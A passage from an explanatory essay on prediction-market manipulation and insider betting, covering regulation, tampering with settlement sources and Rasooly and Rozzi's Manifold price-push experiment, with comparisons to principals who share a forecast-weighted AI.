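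A shared AI would make some of this easier to detect. Bob knows who else shares the robot, so when the cake comes out red, he knows who gained. But Alice's weight is at stake on every observation the AI makes, so she never has to place a suspicious bet. An outsider has no unusual trade to notice, and Bob's only evidence is the dyed cake.

### Rules about who may bet, and on what

American law doesn't allow prediction markets to offer bets on war, terrorism or assassination. Rascoe and Allyn report that such bets appear regularly on Polymarket anyway, because its most popular market operates from Panama, outside the reach of American regulators.

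For other contracts, enforcement has concentrated on stolen information. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets and claims authority over prediction markets, sued Van Dyke on the day prosecutors charged him. According to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal Enforcement Priorities Signal Risk To Prediction Market Users* (2026), this was the CFTC's first insider-trading case over bets on events and its first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule," which covers misused government information. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Bad Bets* (2026) that the CFTC stresses his duty of confidentiality and the nondisclosure agreement he had signed in its complaint. Courts haven't settled whether the law behind these cases covers prediction-market contracts.

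A rule about broken promises of secrecy does little to restrain people who control the event. Popular Information gives the example of Clavicular, an online influencer. Polymarket was taking bets on whether he would announce by the end of 2026 that he and a partner were expecting a baby. Neither he nor a friend he tells has a duty to keep that secret. He also decides whether to make the announcement, so he is in the same position as Armstrong with his list of words.

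Rules that depend on who is betting address the problem more directly. Kalshi disciplined three politicians who had bet on their own election campaigns, according to CoinGeek, and Illinois and New York have banned public officials from trading on inside information. Shi and colleagues' condition suggests that the direction of a candidate's bet matters, because a candidate who bets on losing can win the bet by giving up, while betting on winning adds a reason to campaign hard.

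Polymarket kept its Paris market, but from 19 April it settled the bets using a station at Le Bourget airport instead of the one at Charles de Gaulle, where the sensor now has guards, according to ITC.ua. These changes make tampering harder, which in Eliaz and Spiegler's terms raises the largest safe bet, but the result still depends on a single station.

Governments disagree about whether these markets should operate. In July 2026, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi (2026), *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). In late October, Utah's attorney general criminally charged Kalshi and its two founders with promoting gambling, and the CFTC stepped in to defend the company (Novak (2026), *Trump's CTFC Steps in to Defend Kalshi as Utah Brings Criminal Charges*). The American lawsuits mostly concern whether the exchanges are unlicensed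 gambling businesses, so a ruling for either side wouldn't settle which events are too easy to rig.

An AI's designer could copy only some of these measures. An exchange can ban candidates from betting on their own races while everyone else keeps trading, but a designer using the belief-weighted rule can't stop Alice from having a stake in the cake, because her weight depends on whatever the robot observes. The designer would have to leave the cake's colour out of both Alice's and Bob's weights or, as in Paris, find a measurement that is harder to fake.

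### Pushing a price away from the truth

A trader can also bet to distort an event's forecast probability without influencing the event itself. Politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better, according to Rasooly and Rozzi. In 2003, critics of the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on geopolitical events, feared that terrorists would trade to distract attention from their real targets. The organisers cancelled the market.

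Exaggeration is hard to measure in ordinary forecasting records because nobody can see the belief behind a forecast. On Manifold, a site where users create their own markets, prices are well calibrated overall, so events priced near 40% have happened about 40% of the time. That could be true even if many traders exaggerated, provided their errors cancelled out. Traders have some reason to exaggerate because Manifold ranks users by monthly earnings, which rewards risk much as Witkowski and colleagues' contests do. A trader who cares only about reaching the top could put everything on a contract fairly priced at 5%. This bet breaks even on average, and one time in 20 it pays 20 times the stake.

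Rasooly and Rozzi made false reports in the form of trades on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets with at least 10 traders each. For each market, they randomly chose whether to buy enough contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points, buy enough to lower it by 5, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days. If other traders had disregarded these trades, prices would have quickly returned to their old levels.

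The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down started at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. On average, later trading undid less than half of the push in two months.

Some markets corrected themselves faster than others:

| Feature of the market | Gap after a week, markets with more of it | Gap after a week, markets with less |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the 24 hours before the push | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
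| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site (yes or no) | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, though the others are close. Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. The pattern matches their model, in which a push can last for two reasons. Traders who think the new price is wrong have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop betting before they fully reverse the push. Other traders treat the new price as information and change their beliefs. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, prices returned only about 40% of the way. When the simulated traders fully adopted the market price as their own belief,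 prices didn't return at all.

The push also costs little. In that simulated market, moving the price from 50% to 55% takes about 105.5 units of money and buys 201 contracts that pay 1 unit each. If the true chance is 50%, the contracts are worth 100.5 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose only 5. A push of 10 points would lose about 20.6. As with the quadratic score, the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the lie's size, so small lies cost very little.

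Earlier evidence had suggested that manipulation has little lasting effect on market prices. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that attempted manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition. Prices in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's laboratory market also stayed accurate, but the traders allowed for the chance that somebody wanted the price high. On Manifold, an unexplained five-point move looked like ordinary trading, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that larger moves would have been less convincing.

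Their markets were small, though. They left out any market where the push would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's own currency, an amount worth $2 in charitable donations. They repeated the experiment with 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, this time moving each price by 4 points. They spent $15.72 per market on average and never more than $175. On each of the six days they tracked, prices were still higher on average in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down, although the gap seemed to close faster than before. Nobody has run the same test on the big markets at Polymarket or Kalshi. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer there, because other traders would need more money to undo it. They also think their results understate the danger, since a real manipulator could bet repeatedly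 and vary the amounts.

If an AI planned with the average of its principals' forecasts, weighted by their shares, that average would work like a market price. With only two principals, compared with 27 traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's average market, a false report would meet less resistance, unless Bob answered it with a false report of his own. When a market question resolves, the price finally goes to 0 or 100% regardless of earlier manipulation, and the manipulator's contracts pay out or become worthless. But a principal who misstates the chance of something 10 years away could influence the AI's decisions for the whole decade before losing any weight.
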